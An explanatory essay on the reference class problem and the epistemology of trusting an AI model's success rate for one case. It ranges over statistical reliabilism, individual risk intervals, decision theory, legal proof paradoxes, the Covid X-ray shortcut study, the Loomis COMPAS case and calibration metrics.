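James Beebe proposed a statistical solution in 2004. He first limits the candidates to types whose members all solve the same kind of problem, using the same procedure and the same cognitive architecture. He then applies Salmon's rule and picks the broadest homogeneous type. Dutant and Olsson prove that this fails:

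1. Take any type T that produces some true beliefs and some false ones.
2. Let T+ be the members of T that produced true beliefs. The success rate within T+ is 100%, which differs from the rate for T.
3. So T isn't homogeneous, and Beebe's rule requires a narrower type.
4. The same argument applies to every type that mixes true beliefs with false ones.

If the rule selects any type at all, that type's success rate must be 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false. A belief then counts as reliably formed whenever it is true, so even a lucky guess counts as justified.

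Requiring relevant features to make a larger difference doesn't help much. Suppose a feature counts only if it changes the success rate by at least k percentage points. If a type's success rate is above 50%, it is more than 50 points higher than the 0% rate among its failures. If the type's rate is 50% or lower, it is at least 50 points lower than the 100% rate among its successes. The proof therefore still works for any k below 50.

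Salmon had guarded against this by excluding any subclass that a person can't pick out without referring to the outcome, such as "the questions the model got right". Beebe left this condition out, and restoring it blocks the proof. Dutant and Olsson think a related difficulty remains. They imagine Smith, who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is right much more often when there are maples nearby, and that condition doesn't mention whether his belief is true. Under the repaired rule, his belief could therefore come from a reliable type of process just because he happens to be standing near some maples, although he is very bad at recognising them.

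A similar case with AI is a model that answers "yes, these drugs interact" to every question. It will be right more often about pairs of drugs that the same liver enzyme breaks down. The shared enzyme is a fact about the drugs, fixed before anyone asks the question, and it makes the model's answer more likely to be right, but it is no reason to regard the model as a good source.

Dutant and Olsson argue that Beebe's rule is in effect a way to find the probability that one belief is true, which isn't what reliabilists need. The doctor might be happy with that probability, but she would still have to decide which features to allow. She can't determine that from the frequencies, because without some restriction the rule always makes the figure 0 or 1. Roth and Tolbert similarly conclude in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem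 for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

### Letting a statistical model choose

Instead of picking one class, the doctor could combine several features in a statistical model. A very simple one assumes that topic and language are unrelated among the questions the medical model gets right, and also among those it gets wrong. The odds of a right answer are 19 to 1 overall, 49 to 1 on drug interactions and 4 to 1 in Portuguese. Under this assumption, the odds for a question with both features are

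49 × 4 / 19 ≈ 10.3 to 1,

or a probability of about 91%. This is a sensible guess, and probably a better one than 67%. It depends, though, on Portuguese doing about as much damage on drug questions as on other questions, and only three of the test questions provide evidence about that.

Edward Cheng and James Franklin both propose choosing a reference class by choosing which variables to include in a model. Cheng would use the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves as a model fits the data better and worsens as it gains variables. Franklin would start with every available variable and use a standard procedure to remove the irrelevant ones. Buchholz thinks these methods suit cases like Shonubi's, which have few variables. They work poorly when the data have more features than cases, such as when each photograph in a collection has more pixels than the collection has photographs.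 A conventional model that uses all the features will then *overfit*, meaning it learns chance patterns in its sample and predicts new cases badly, while a simpler model will leave out features that matter.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks overcome some instances of the problem. A network can take in every feature at once, so it starts from the narrowest class the data allow. Training then adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the training data. He reasons that if the errors have reached their minimum, the network must have taken account of every relevant feature, because using a missed one would reduce them further. The usual training method also tends to find solutions with small weights, which he expects to reduce the influence of irrelevant features. The network would then be using Salmon's ideal class, which is defined by all the relevant features and no others.

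Buchholz supports this with a finding by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues. As a model grows, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, as the theory of overfitting predicts. But once the model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, its errors fall again, often below their earlier minimum. Buchholz acknowledges that training may stop short of the true minimum, that small changes to an input can fool many networks, and that his argument assumes new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

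The argument is more convincing about prediction than about reference classes. Features with small weights can still affect a network's output, and a network that fits its training data perfectly has also fitted any mislabelled examples. Good performance on new data therefore doesn't show that the network has used only the relevant features. Buchholz also limits his claim to making predictions, not assigning probabilities, but the doctor needs a probability. If the medical model is itself a deep network, she already has its prediction and wants to know how far to trust it. The model's 95% score is still an average over a class of questions.

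The developer could train a second network to estimate, from a question's text, how likely the medical model is to answer it correctly. But the medical model made only 100 errors on the test, and only one was on a Portuguese drug-interaction question. The second network's estimate for the doctor's question would depend heavily on how it generalised from other kinds of question, and another network with an equally good record might give her a different estimate.

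### When valid methods disagree

Medical researchers have documented disagreements of this kind for decades. Stern (2010) reviews the evidence in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*. In the best study, Stanley Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally good at matching the death rates and at separating the patients who died from those who survived. Their average predictions differed by only one percentage point, but their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%.

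The two models used 12 and 13 risk factors but shared only three: coma, blood oxygen and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. In effect, they put the same patient into two different reference classes. When Ewout Steyerberg and colleagues applied four models of death after a heart attack to 40,830 patients, they also found that the models had similar validity but agreed poorly in their predictions for individuals. Some of the other studies Stern cites are weaker evidence because they compared models that weren't equally accurate.

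Stern uses a small example to explain how equally good models can disagree. Six patients have an average risk of 50%, and three of them go on to have the event. A method divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine such methods, all equally accurate, but every patient is in the high-risk group under some and the low-risk group under others. Each patient who has the event is in the low-risk group under three of the nine.

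Stern concludes that there is no unique way to distribute risk among individuals and that "risk is in the eye of the beholder". The six-patient example doesn't quite establish the second claim. It shows that a good statistical record doesn't determine each person's risk figure, but people might still have true risks that none of the methods finds. The example fits well with Dawid's view that individual risks are relative to a body of information, since the two intensive-care models used different information.

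A doctor with both predictions and enough records could do better than choose between them. She could look at the patients to whom one model gave about 30% and the other about 60%, and count how many died. This group is the overlap of two classes, like the one the Lisbon doctor would like to use, and it would contain fewer patients than either class.

Lemeshow and colleagues advised against using such models to decide individual patients' care, but accepted them for comparing hospitals and grouping patients in clinical trials. Stern says only that anyone who uses them for individuals should know that valid methods can give very different results.

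### A margin of error for one person

A dispute about violent offenders raised the question of whether a statistician can put a margin of error on an individual's risk. Psychologists have developed tools that place an offender in a category and report how many past members of that category were violent again. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) pointed out in *Authors' reply* that people use these tools for "life-and-death decisions about individuals". They had started the dispute earlier that year by arguing that the tools are far too imprecise for such decisions.

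One of the tools divided 618 violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people were violent again. Hart and his co-authors calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group, and another of 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They used the same formula for both, a standard one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

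Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. They set n to 116 for the group and to 1 for the individual. They called the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals because the individual intervals were so wide and overlapped so much. The same method would give the medical model's 95% an individual interval of 19% to almost 100%, whether the developer had tested it on 2,000 questions or two million.

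Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that substituting 1 for n makes no sense. The formula describes the uncertainty in a proportion observed among n people. The 35% came from 116 people, and a sample of one could only have given 0% or 100%.

In a longer rebuttal, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) take no position on whether courts should use the tools, but they say the statistical argument against the tools should play "no role in reasoned discussions". They distinguish a *confidence interval*, a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a category's rate, from a *prediction interval*, a range for a future observation. For one offender, that observation will be 0 (no violence) or 1 (violence). An interval from 3% to 91% contains neither 0 nor 1, so it is certain to be wrong as a prediction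 of the outcome.

A sensible 95% prediction for a yes-or-no outcome would be a list containing "violent", "not violent" or both. If the rate of violence is 35%, the list has to contain both, even if the statistician knows the rate exactly. That list is unhelpful, but it reflects no uncertainty beyond what the 35% already measures. Similarly, a user who knows that a model's success rate is exactly 95% is still unsure whether the next answer will be right, and the 95% already measures that uncertainty.

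Hart and his co-authors might instead have wanted a range for the offender's own risk. Imrey and Dawid allow that people may have individual risks, and define a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. Two members with risks of 10% and 60%, for example, would average 35%. But setting n to 1 gives an interval of 3% to 91% whether everyone in the category has a 35% risk, or 35% are certain to be violent and the rest certain not to be. The interval therefore can't measure how much the risks vary.

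Mossman and Sellke add that if someone knows only an offender's category, hidden differences within it shouldn't affect their choices. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, illustrates this with two sisters, Mary and Kathy, who bet on pennies from nine jars by trading tickets that pay $1 if the next penny came from the Denver mint. Mossman took the numbers from the violence data, so each jar matches a category of offenders. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, Mary is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket at 17 cents. An "individual" interval of 1% to 86% for the next penny wouldn't help her set a price, and she would be foolish to think she knew almost nothing about that penny.

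Kathy would gladly pay 17 cents for the same ticket. She has seen the same draws, but she also knows that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily over the years their aunt filled the jars. She therefore uses the results from the other jars as well. The sisters disagree about a single penny because they use different groups of past draws to judge it.

Hart and his co-authors were right that a precise rate for a category doesn't show that its members are alike. The penny story makes this easy to overlook, because once Mary knows which jar a well-mixed penny will come from, she can find out little else about it. But a court can usually learn more about an offender, and a doctor can look up two drugs in a reference book.

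The Lisbon doctor's interval of 9% to 99% is a genuine confidence interval, although it looks much like the ones for individual offenders. It is wide because the developer tested the model on only three Portuguese drug-interaction questions. If the developer had tested 300 and the model had got 200 right, the interval would run from about 61% to 72%. The extra questions would not narrow an interval calculated with n set to 1.

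## Whether a high success rate is enough for belief or action in one case

Suppose a user has settled on a group of past cases and is rightly 95% confident that the model's answer is correct. They still have to decide whether to believe the answer and whether to act on it, and these are separate decisions. People carry umbrellas without believing it will rain, and a walker may believe a mushroom is edible but still refuse to eat it.

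### One draw from two packs

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a man who has to draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other has 25 black and 1 red. A red card will send him to eternal happiness and a black one to eternal misery. Obviously he should draw from the mostly red pack, where the probability of red is 25/26, or about 96%. But Peirce found it hard to say why. He thought a probability is the rate at which a kind of reasoning leads to the truth over a long series of cases, and this man will draw only once. If he gets the black card, the success of other people who reasoned the same way is no use to him.

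Peirce concluded that the man can be logical only if he cares about more than himself. In a passage that Höltgen quotes, Peirce wrote that a logical person's concerns must include "the whole community". Someone who cares about everybody who will ever face such a choice has a long series of choices to consider, and over that series the mostly red pack saves far more people.

This explanation seems wrong. A thoroughly selfish man would also be foolish to choose the mostly black pack. Hilary Putnam, who discussed the puzzle in 1987, doubted that altruism had anything to do with it.

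Decision theorists usually answer Peirce without mentioning a series. They give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the person values it, and weight it by its probability. The *expected utility* of drawing from the mostly red pack is

(25/26) × u(happiness) + (1/26) × u(misery),

and the mostly black pack swaps the two fractions. The mostly red pack comes out ahead by (24/26) × (u(happiness) − u(misery)), which is positive for anyone who prefers happiness. (Peirce's stakes cause trouble if they are literally infinite, because both sums are then undefined. Large finite stakes raise the same puzzle.)

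A weighted average can matter even to someone who draws only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The conditions concern single gambles, so the proof doesn't depend on repetition. Peirce's case doesn't require the full theorem. The cards in each pack can be numbered so that card 1 is red in both packs, card 2 is black in both, and cards 3 to 26 are red in the mostly red pack and black in the other. If the man is equally likely to draw any number, choosing the mostly red pack gives him happiness instead of misery on 24 numbers and makes no difference on the other two.

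A man who wants a red card has good reason to choose the mostly red pack, though he may still not draw one. This reasoning assumes that he should base his credence on the mix of cards, which is easier to accept for a shuffled pack than for an AI model's past answers.

Few real choices are as simple as Peirce's, because acting on a wrong answer usually costs more or less than acting on a right one gains. If a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, compared with not acting, then acting on it has positive expected utility when

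p / (1 − p) > L / G.

At 95%, the odds of a right answer are 19 to 1, so a user should act only if the harm from a wrong answer would be less than 19 times the benefit of a right one. Suppose the model tells the Lisbon doctor that her patient's two drugs are safe together. If the combination would do 30 times as much harm if the model is wrong as it would do good if the model is right, a credence of 95% isn't enough for her to prescribe it. The 98% from the test's drug-interaction questions would be enough, but the 80% from its Portuguese questions would be far too low. Whether she should prescribe the combination therefore depends on which comparison group she uses.

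### Thousands of decisions and one patient

A hospital has the long series that Peirce's man lacked. Höltgen proves a result about what such a series offers, and it applies to a finite set of decisions, with no appeal to an endless sequence or to true underlying chances. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability pᵢ to each of d events, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Höltgen calls the forecasts calibrated on a set of events if, over that set,

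Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ.

Calibrated forecasts give the right *number* of events without identifying which ones will happen. Now let uᵢ(1) be the utility if event i happens and uᵢ(0) the utility if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated on every set of cases with the same uᵢ(1), and also on every set with the same uᵢ(0). Then

Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)].

The left side is the total utility the decision-maker actually gets, and the right side is the total they expected. The proof is that among cases where success is worth the same amount, only the number of successes affects the total, and the forecasts get that number right. So if a hospital has forecasts of this quality for two policies, the policy with the higher expected total will do better.

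The condition about equal utility matters a great deal. Imagine that a hospital acts on 10,000 answers from the invented medical model, 9,000 about common conditions and 1,000 about rare ones. A wrong answer costs 1 unit for a common condition and 20 for a rare one. A manager who gives every answer a 95% chance of being right makes a bad mistake:

| Questions | Errors expected at 95% | Expected cost | Actual errors | Actual cost |
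|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 450 | 450 | 90 | 90 |
| Rare | 50 | 1,000 | 410 | 8,200 |
| All | 500 | 1,450 | 500 | 8,290 |

The manager predicts the number of errors exactly but underestimates their cost by a factor of almost six. Using success rates of 99% for common conditions and 59% for rare ones would have given the right cost, though the manager still would not know which answers were wrong.

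The more policies a hospital wants to compare, the better its forecasts must be. There are 2^d ways to make d yes-or-no decisions, and Höltgen points out that comparing all of them would require perfect forecasts. In practice a hospital compares a few sensible rules, such as acting on every answer above some level of confidence. It can't check its forecasts in advance, so it has to rely on their past record. Höltgen shows that a good record seldom arises by luck. If forecasts are off by 20 percentage points on average across a population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would have an average error below 5 points. This reassures a hospital only if its past cases are like a fair sample of those to come.

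A high success rate does not forecast what will happen to one patient. A single forecast is calibrated in Höltgen's sense only if it is 0% or 100% and correct, and a forecast of 95% always misses by 5 or 95 percentage points. He argues that people should justify policies instead of single acts, much as courts often judge a decision by the reasons behind it. He accepts that this is harder for someone who makes only a few grave choices, such as how to treat breast cancer. Calibration is too much to hope for on so few choices, and he thinks they may warrant more caution than small, repeated decisions.

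A doctor and a patient might therefore reasonably disagree. Suppose one treatment cures 95% of patients and kills the rest, while another leaves everyone alive with a lasting disability. A hospital that adds up the results might favour the first, while a patient who can't offset her own death against other people's cures might choose the second. Some decision theorists would say that she puts a very low utility on death, while Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worst outcomes. On either account, caution can change her choice of treatment because the safer one has a less attractive best outcome. Peirce's two packs offer the same prizes, so she would still choose the mostly red one.

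### The lottery, the rodeo and the bus

Believing an answer outright differs from betting on it, because someone who believes it treats the question as settled and stops looking for more evidence. Many philosophers doubt that a high probability is ever enough to justify that, and they usually argue from three cases.

Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961:

1. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing.
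2. A person may believe anything that is at least 99.9% probable.
3. So a person may believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket.
4. A person who may believe each of several things may believe all of them together.
5. So a person may believe that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win.

Kyburg rejected the fourth step, and others reject the second. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery restores the paradox. A user with a threshold of 95% faces the same problem with the medical model's 2,000 test answers. If they know only the overall score, their threshold allows them to believe that each individual answer is right, even though they know that 100 are wrong.

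The lottery also raises a puzzle about knowledge. Before the result comes out, someone holding one of a million tickets doesn't seem to know that it has lost. They do seem to know once they read the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than once in a million.

L. Jonathan Cohen's Gatecrasher case, from 1977, moves the problem into court. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets and have no witnesses. They sue John, a spectator picked at random:

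1. A civil court should find for the organisers if their claim is more probable than not.
2. The court knows nothing about John except that he was there, so the probability that he didn't pay is 501/1,000, or 50.1%.
3. So the court should order John to pay.

The same argument works against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Later writers often raise the share of gatecrashers to well over 90%, and many people still think the verdict would be wrong.

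The Blue Bus case adds a comparison with a witness. In the version that Vandenburgh (2023) uses in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, a bus causes a crash, nobody can identify it, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city:

1. A civil court should hold a company liable if it is more probable than not that the company's bus caused the crash.
2. The company's share of the buses makes that 80% probable.
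3. So the court should hold Blue Bus liable.

Most people reject this conclusion, yet they would probably accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. The psychologist Gary Wells found in 1992 that people could give the same probability for both kinds of evidence and still be much less willing to hold the company liable when the evidence was statistical.

Legal incentives may partly explain the reluctance. If courts assigned liability by market share, Blue Bus would pay for every unexplained crash and its small competitors would pay for none, so the competitors would have little reason to drive carefully. That would explain the verdict without showing that anything is wrong with *believing* that a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible. But it doesn't explain the lottery case, which doesn't involve a court.

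### What statistical evidence might lack

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge has to be *sensitive*, meaning that the person wouldn't have held the belief if it had been false. A ticket owner who relies on the odds fails this test, because she would have been just as sure of losing if her ticket had won. The Blue Bus evidence fails too, because the company would still run 80% of the buses if a competitor's bus had caused the crash. The newspaper reader comes closer to passing, because the paper would almost certainly have printed the ticket's number if it had won. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used this idea in 2012 to explain the courts' attitude to statistical evidence. The law gives John no reason to pay if he would lose the case whether or not he paid.

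Requiring sensitivity would rule out a lot of ordinary knowledge. In Ernest Sosa's example, a person drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of an apartment block. They surely know that it will soon be in the basement, but they would have believed the same thing if it had snagged on the way down. Predictions are often like this, because whatever would make them false happens after they are made.

Sosa and others prefer a condition called *safety*, which requires that the belief couldn't easily have been false. Philosophers define this using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have gone. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby worlds where the person still holds it. The belief about the rubbish is safe because bags hardly ever snag, but the belief about the lottery ticket isn't, because a slightly different tumble of the balls would have made it false.

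A difficulty for safety is that it can depend on facts unconnected to the person's evidence. Suppose every competitor's bus was locked in a depot on the night of the crash, and nobody in court knows this. The belief that a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible then couldn't easily have been false, so it is safe. But the court's only evidence is still the 80% figure, and the case against Blue Bus hardly seems stronger than before.

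Mathematics causes another problem. Vandenburgh says that a belief formed from a model's output is safe if it is true in the nearby worlds where the model gives the same output. If the answer to Bob's algebra problem is 42, it is 42 in every possible world, so his belief is safe even if the model guessed. The usual repair is to consider the nearby worlds where the same method gives a different answer. Bob's belief is then unsafe if the model could easily have answered 41. If the model samples its answers and gets this question right on 95% of runs, it would have given him a wrong answer on one run in twenty, and it isn't clear whether that counts as "easily".

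Martin Smith says that evidence gives *normic support* to a claim when more explanation would be needed if the evidence were true and the claim false than if both were true. If a witness says that the bus was blue and it wasn't, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps the light was bad or the witness was lying. But if a company with 20% of the buses caused the crash, nothing needs explaining, because that happens all the time.

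Critics of Smith's account point to DNA evidence. Suppose the police search a database and find one person whose DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and the chance that an innocent person would match is one in a billion. A coincidental match would be extremely unlikely, but like a lottery win, it needn't have any further explanation. Smith's account therefore seems to give the match less weight than the word of one witness, who is far more likely to be wrong.

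Normic support is also hard to apply to language models. A wrong answer from a pocket calculator would need explaining. But a model that gets 5% of questions wrong does so while working normally, so its mistakes seem to need no special explanation, like the competitor's bus and unlike the witness's error. Still, an engineer who had seen the model answer thousands of simple dosage questions correctly might well want to know why it failed on the next one.

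### Reliability as a reason for belief

Reliabilists about algorithms ask for less. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced *computational reliabilism* in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán says that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. People need *reliability indicators* rather than an understanding of the algorithm's inner workings. He sorts these indicators into technical performance, fit with established science and expert knowledge, and acceptance by a wider community after debate and replication.

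Checking a diagnostic model against the records of earlier patients is one indicator of reliability. Indicators can also count against a system. The makers of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, didn't test its software properly, and it gave patients overdoses of radiation. Durán allows that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

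In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán based reliability on frequencies. He now prefers propensities, meaning how the algorithm would perform over a suitable range of cases. In both versions, reliability is a property of the algorithm, so every output of a reliable algorithm is equally justified, including the wrong ones. The theory also inherits the generality problem, because someone has to decide which range of cases is suitable.

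Durán doesn't think a high score is enough to justify believing a single output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces, and reported an AUC of 0.954. This is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads it as an accuracy of about 95%, but his main argument doesn't depend on the mistake. Crime is a legal and social category, and no accepted science connects it to the distance between someone's eyes, so he says nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because the network classifies them as one.

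This verdict is sensible, but it raises a difficulty for Durán's theory. If the indicators are only *evidence* that an algorithm is usually right, enough success on new photographs should eventually outweigh the missing science. If they are a further requirement, being usually right isn't what justifies belief after all. Durán doesn't have to choose in this case because he doubts the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

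### Why trust might need knowledge

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability is the wrong standard. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry.
2. People should believe only what they know.
3. So a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
4. Knowledge requires a belief to be true for the right reason, and to be safe from error.
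5. A model can be reliable without meeting that requirement.
6. So a reliable model may not deserve trust.

His main example comes from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when several teams announced networks that could apparently detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks were detecting. Their first dataset followed the usual method. The Covid-positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients, which a public collection had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one American hospital. A second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, drew on 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. The researchers kept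 only suitable front-on views from each source.

Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Performance dropped by a similar amount when networks were trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset. In the first dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a network could score well by recognising the source. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, calls this "worst-case confounding".

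DeGrave and his colleagues then edited some images. Radiographers put a letter on each X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter differed between sources. Swapping the letters between a positive image and a negative one divided the network's odds of Covid by almost 280 for the first and multiplied them by about a million for the second. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These changes were far larger than those from moving random patches of the same size. (Vandenburgh's summary mixes up which source the positive images came from, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

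The networks had probably learned something about lungs as well. A separate program made negative images look convincingly positive partly by making the lungs cloudier, as Covid does. But the researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Some of the networks' success on the Spanish images may also have come from shortcuts that happened to work in both places, such as the patient's position. DeGrave thought hospitals had rarely or never used such models to treat patients. His co-author Joseph Janizek warned that a system like this can appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many images.

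The study shows that a high test score can mislead, but it doesn't quite show that reliability is insufficient. The networks did badly in new hospitals, so a reliabilist can call them unreliable there. Vandenburgh needs an example of a model that keeps getting the right answers for a bad reason. His better example is a bird classifier that calls a bird a gull whenever there is water behind it. The classifier could be right nearly all the time, because gulls do live near water. But even when it correctly identifies a gull, it would have called a warbler on the same beach a gull too.

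Using an irrelevant feature isn't always harmful, as another of Vandenburgh's examples shows. A program has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant number that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. Although y can affect z, the program is always right, because z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1. A user can therefore rely on it completely. So the problem with the gull classifier is that the background can change its answer.

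Premise 2 is the most doubtful part of the argument. If people should believe only what they know, a doctor who follows good evidence to a false conclusion has believed something she shouldn't have, and many philosophers find that too harsh. Vandenburgh also extends the premise to action, which conflicts with Peirce's puzzle, where the man has every reason to choose the mostly red pack even though he doesn't know he will draw a red card.

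### Outputs that respond to the case

Vandenburgh compares outputs of this kind to the statistics in the Blue Bus case, but the comparison fits some models much better than others. The bus company's market share would have been the same whoever caused the crash. A model's output usually depends on the image or question it is given, so it is more like a witness's report.

In a hospital where 2% of patients have Covid, a detector that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, but its answers are no more evidence about a particular patient than the market share is about the crash. Another detector flags 90% of the patients who have Covid and 5% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 patients, it correctly flags 180 and correctly clears 9,310, so its accuracy is about 95%. This is lower than the first detector's accuracy, but its answers are evidence about the patient, because a flag multiplies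 the odds of Covid by 0.90/0.05, or 18. It also flags 490 patients without Covid, so only 27% of its flags are right, compared with 99.8% of its clearances. A doctor who applied the overall 95% to a flag would greatly overestimate the chance that the patient has Covid.

It isn't enough for a model to respond to the case if it responds to the wrong part of it. The Covid networks reacted strongly to each image, but often to the lettering. They resembled a witness who didn't see the bus and says it was blue because Blue Bus runs most of the routes on that street. Such a witness might be right 80% of the time, but their testimony would still only reflect the company's market share.

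So an output is bare statistical evidence if the model would have given it whether or not it was true, and better evidence if the model responds to the features that make it true. A test score alone often can't show which kind of evidence an output is, since a model can get a perfect score by using a shortcut that works throughout the test. Experiments like the one with swapped letters can show the difference. Vandenburgh adds that even good features may fail where lookalikes are common. If a model mistakes the lung disease SARS for Covid, then in a hospital with many SARS patients even its correct Covid diagnoses could easily have been wrong.

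A user's reason for trusting a model is often statistical, even when the output is not. This doesn't by itself make that trust unjustified, because trust in a human witness also depends partly on how often such witnesses are right. However, a court can question a witness about what they saw, and a risk score is much harder to question.

### When the decision affects someone else

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable model can justify belief even if nobody can explain its output, just as an expert birdwatcher can recognise a species at a glance without being able to say how. But they think that decisions such as whether to release a prisoner also need a *moral* justification, which requires that the person affected can contest the decision and that somebody is answerable for it. A prisoner can't raise extenuating circumstances with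 a risk model that has no way to use them as input. They also argue that a precise re-arrest rate among 10,000 prisoners doesn't explain why one particular prisoner is likely to be re-arrested.

Smart and colleagues propose a human "wrapper" of procedures that let people challenge a model's outputs and hold its designers and users responsible. Their argument therefore limits what officials may do with an output without settling how confident they should be that it is right. A judge could reasonably be 95% sure of a prediction and still owe the defendant a hearing about it.

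The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already faced this question in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

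Loomis argued, among other things, that the scores violated his right to an individualised sentence because they came from data about groups. COMPAS's guide supported him to some extent, since it describes risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups, not individuals. The state's corrections department had also explained that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

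The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him without dissent. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Any report that includes the scores must carry written warnings that they can identify "groups of high-risk offenders" but not "a particular high-risk individual", that the company keeps its method secret, that some studies raise concerns about bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population.

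The warning about groups is hard to take literally, because a score that gave no information about the defendant would be irrelevant to the sentence, and the court would have had no reason to allow it. A more sensible reading is that the score gives a probability based on similar people but can't show that this defendant will reoffend. Most evidence about the future has the same limitation, including the criminal record that the judge also used.

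The court required judges to name other factors that *independently* support the sentence. In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court concluded that the scores had received "little or no weight". If the requirement is read strictly, it is hard to see how a score could ever properly change a sentence.

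## Confidence scores and calibration

COMPAS scores each defendant separately, whereas the hypothetical medical model's 95% is the same for every question. A developer could replace the 95% with a *confidence score* for each output, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability that the output is right. The score might come from the model itself, a second model, or a table of past results. A doctor could then act on an answer scored 0.99 and double-check one scored 0.6. However, nobody can tell from a single output whether its score was accurate.

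### Calibration

Evaluators usually check scores by comparing them with frequencies. Let s(x) be the score for the answer to question x, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are *calibrated* if, for every value r,

P(Y = 1 | s(x) = r) = r.

If confidence scores are calibrated, 80% of the outputs that get a score of 0.8 are right. A score like 0.8137 rarely occurs twice, so evaluators group nearby scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the mean score in a bin and the share of right answers in it, with each bin weighted by its number of outputs.

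A developer can pass this test without knowing anything about individual questions. Suppose they attach a score of 0.95 to every answer the medical model gives. All 2,000 test answers fall into one bin and 1,900 of them are right, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model gets 99% of common questions right and 59% of rare ones, and the score is the same for both.

Two other measures reveal the problem. The *Brier score* is the average of (s(x) − Y)², so lower is better. The *AUROC*, called AUC in the study of criminals' faces, is here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Scores that can't separate right answers from wrong ones have an AUROC of 0.5.

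| Scores for the medical model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every question | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for common questions, 0.59 for rare ones | 0 | 0.033 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 for common questions, 0.50 for rare ones | 0.36 | 0.171 | 0.88 |

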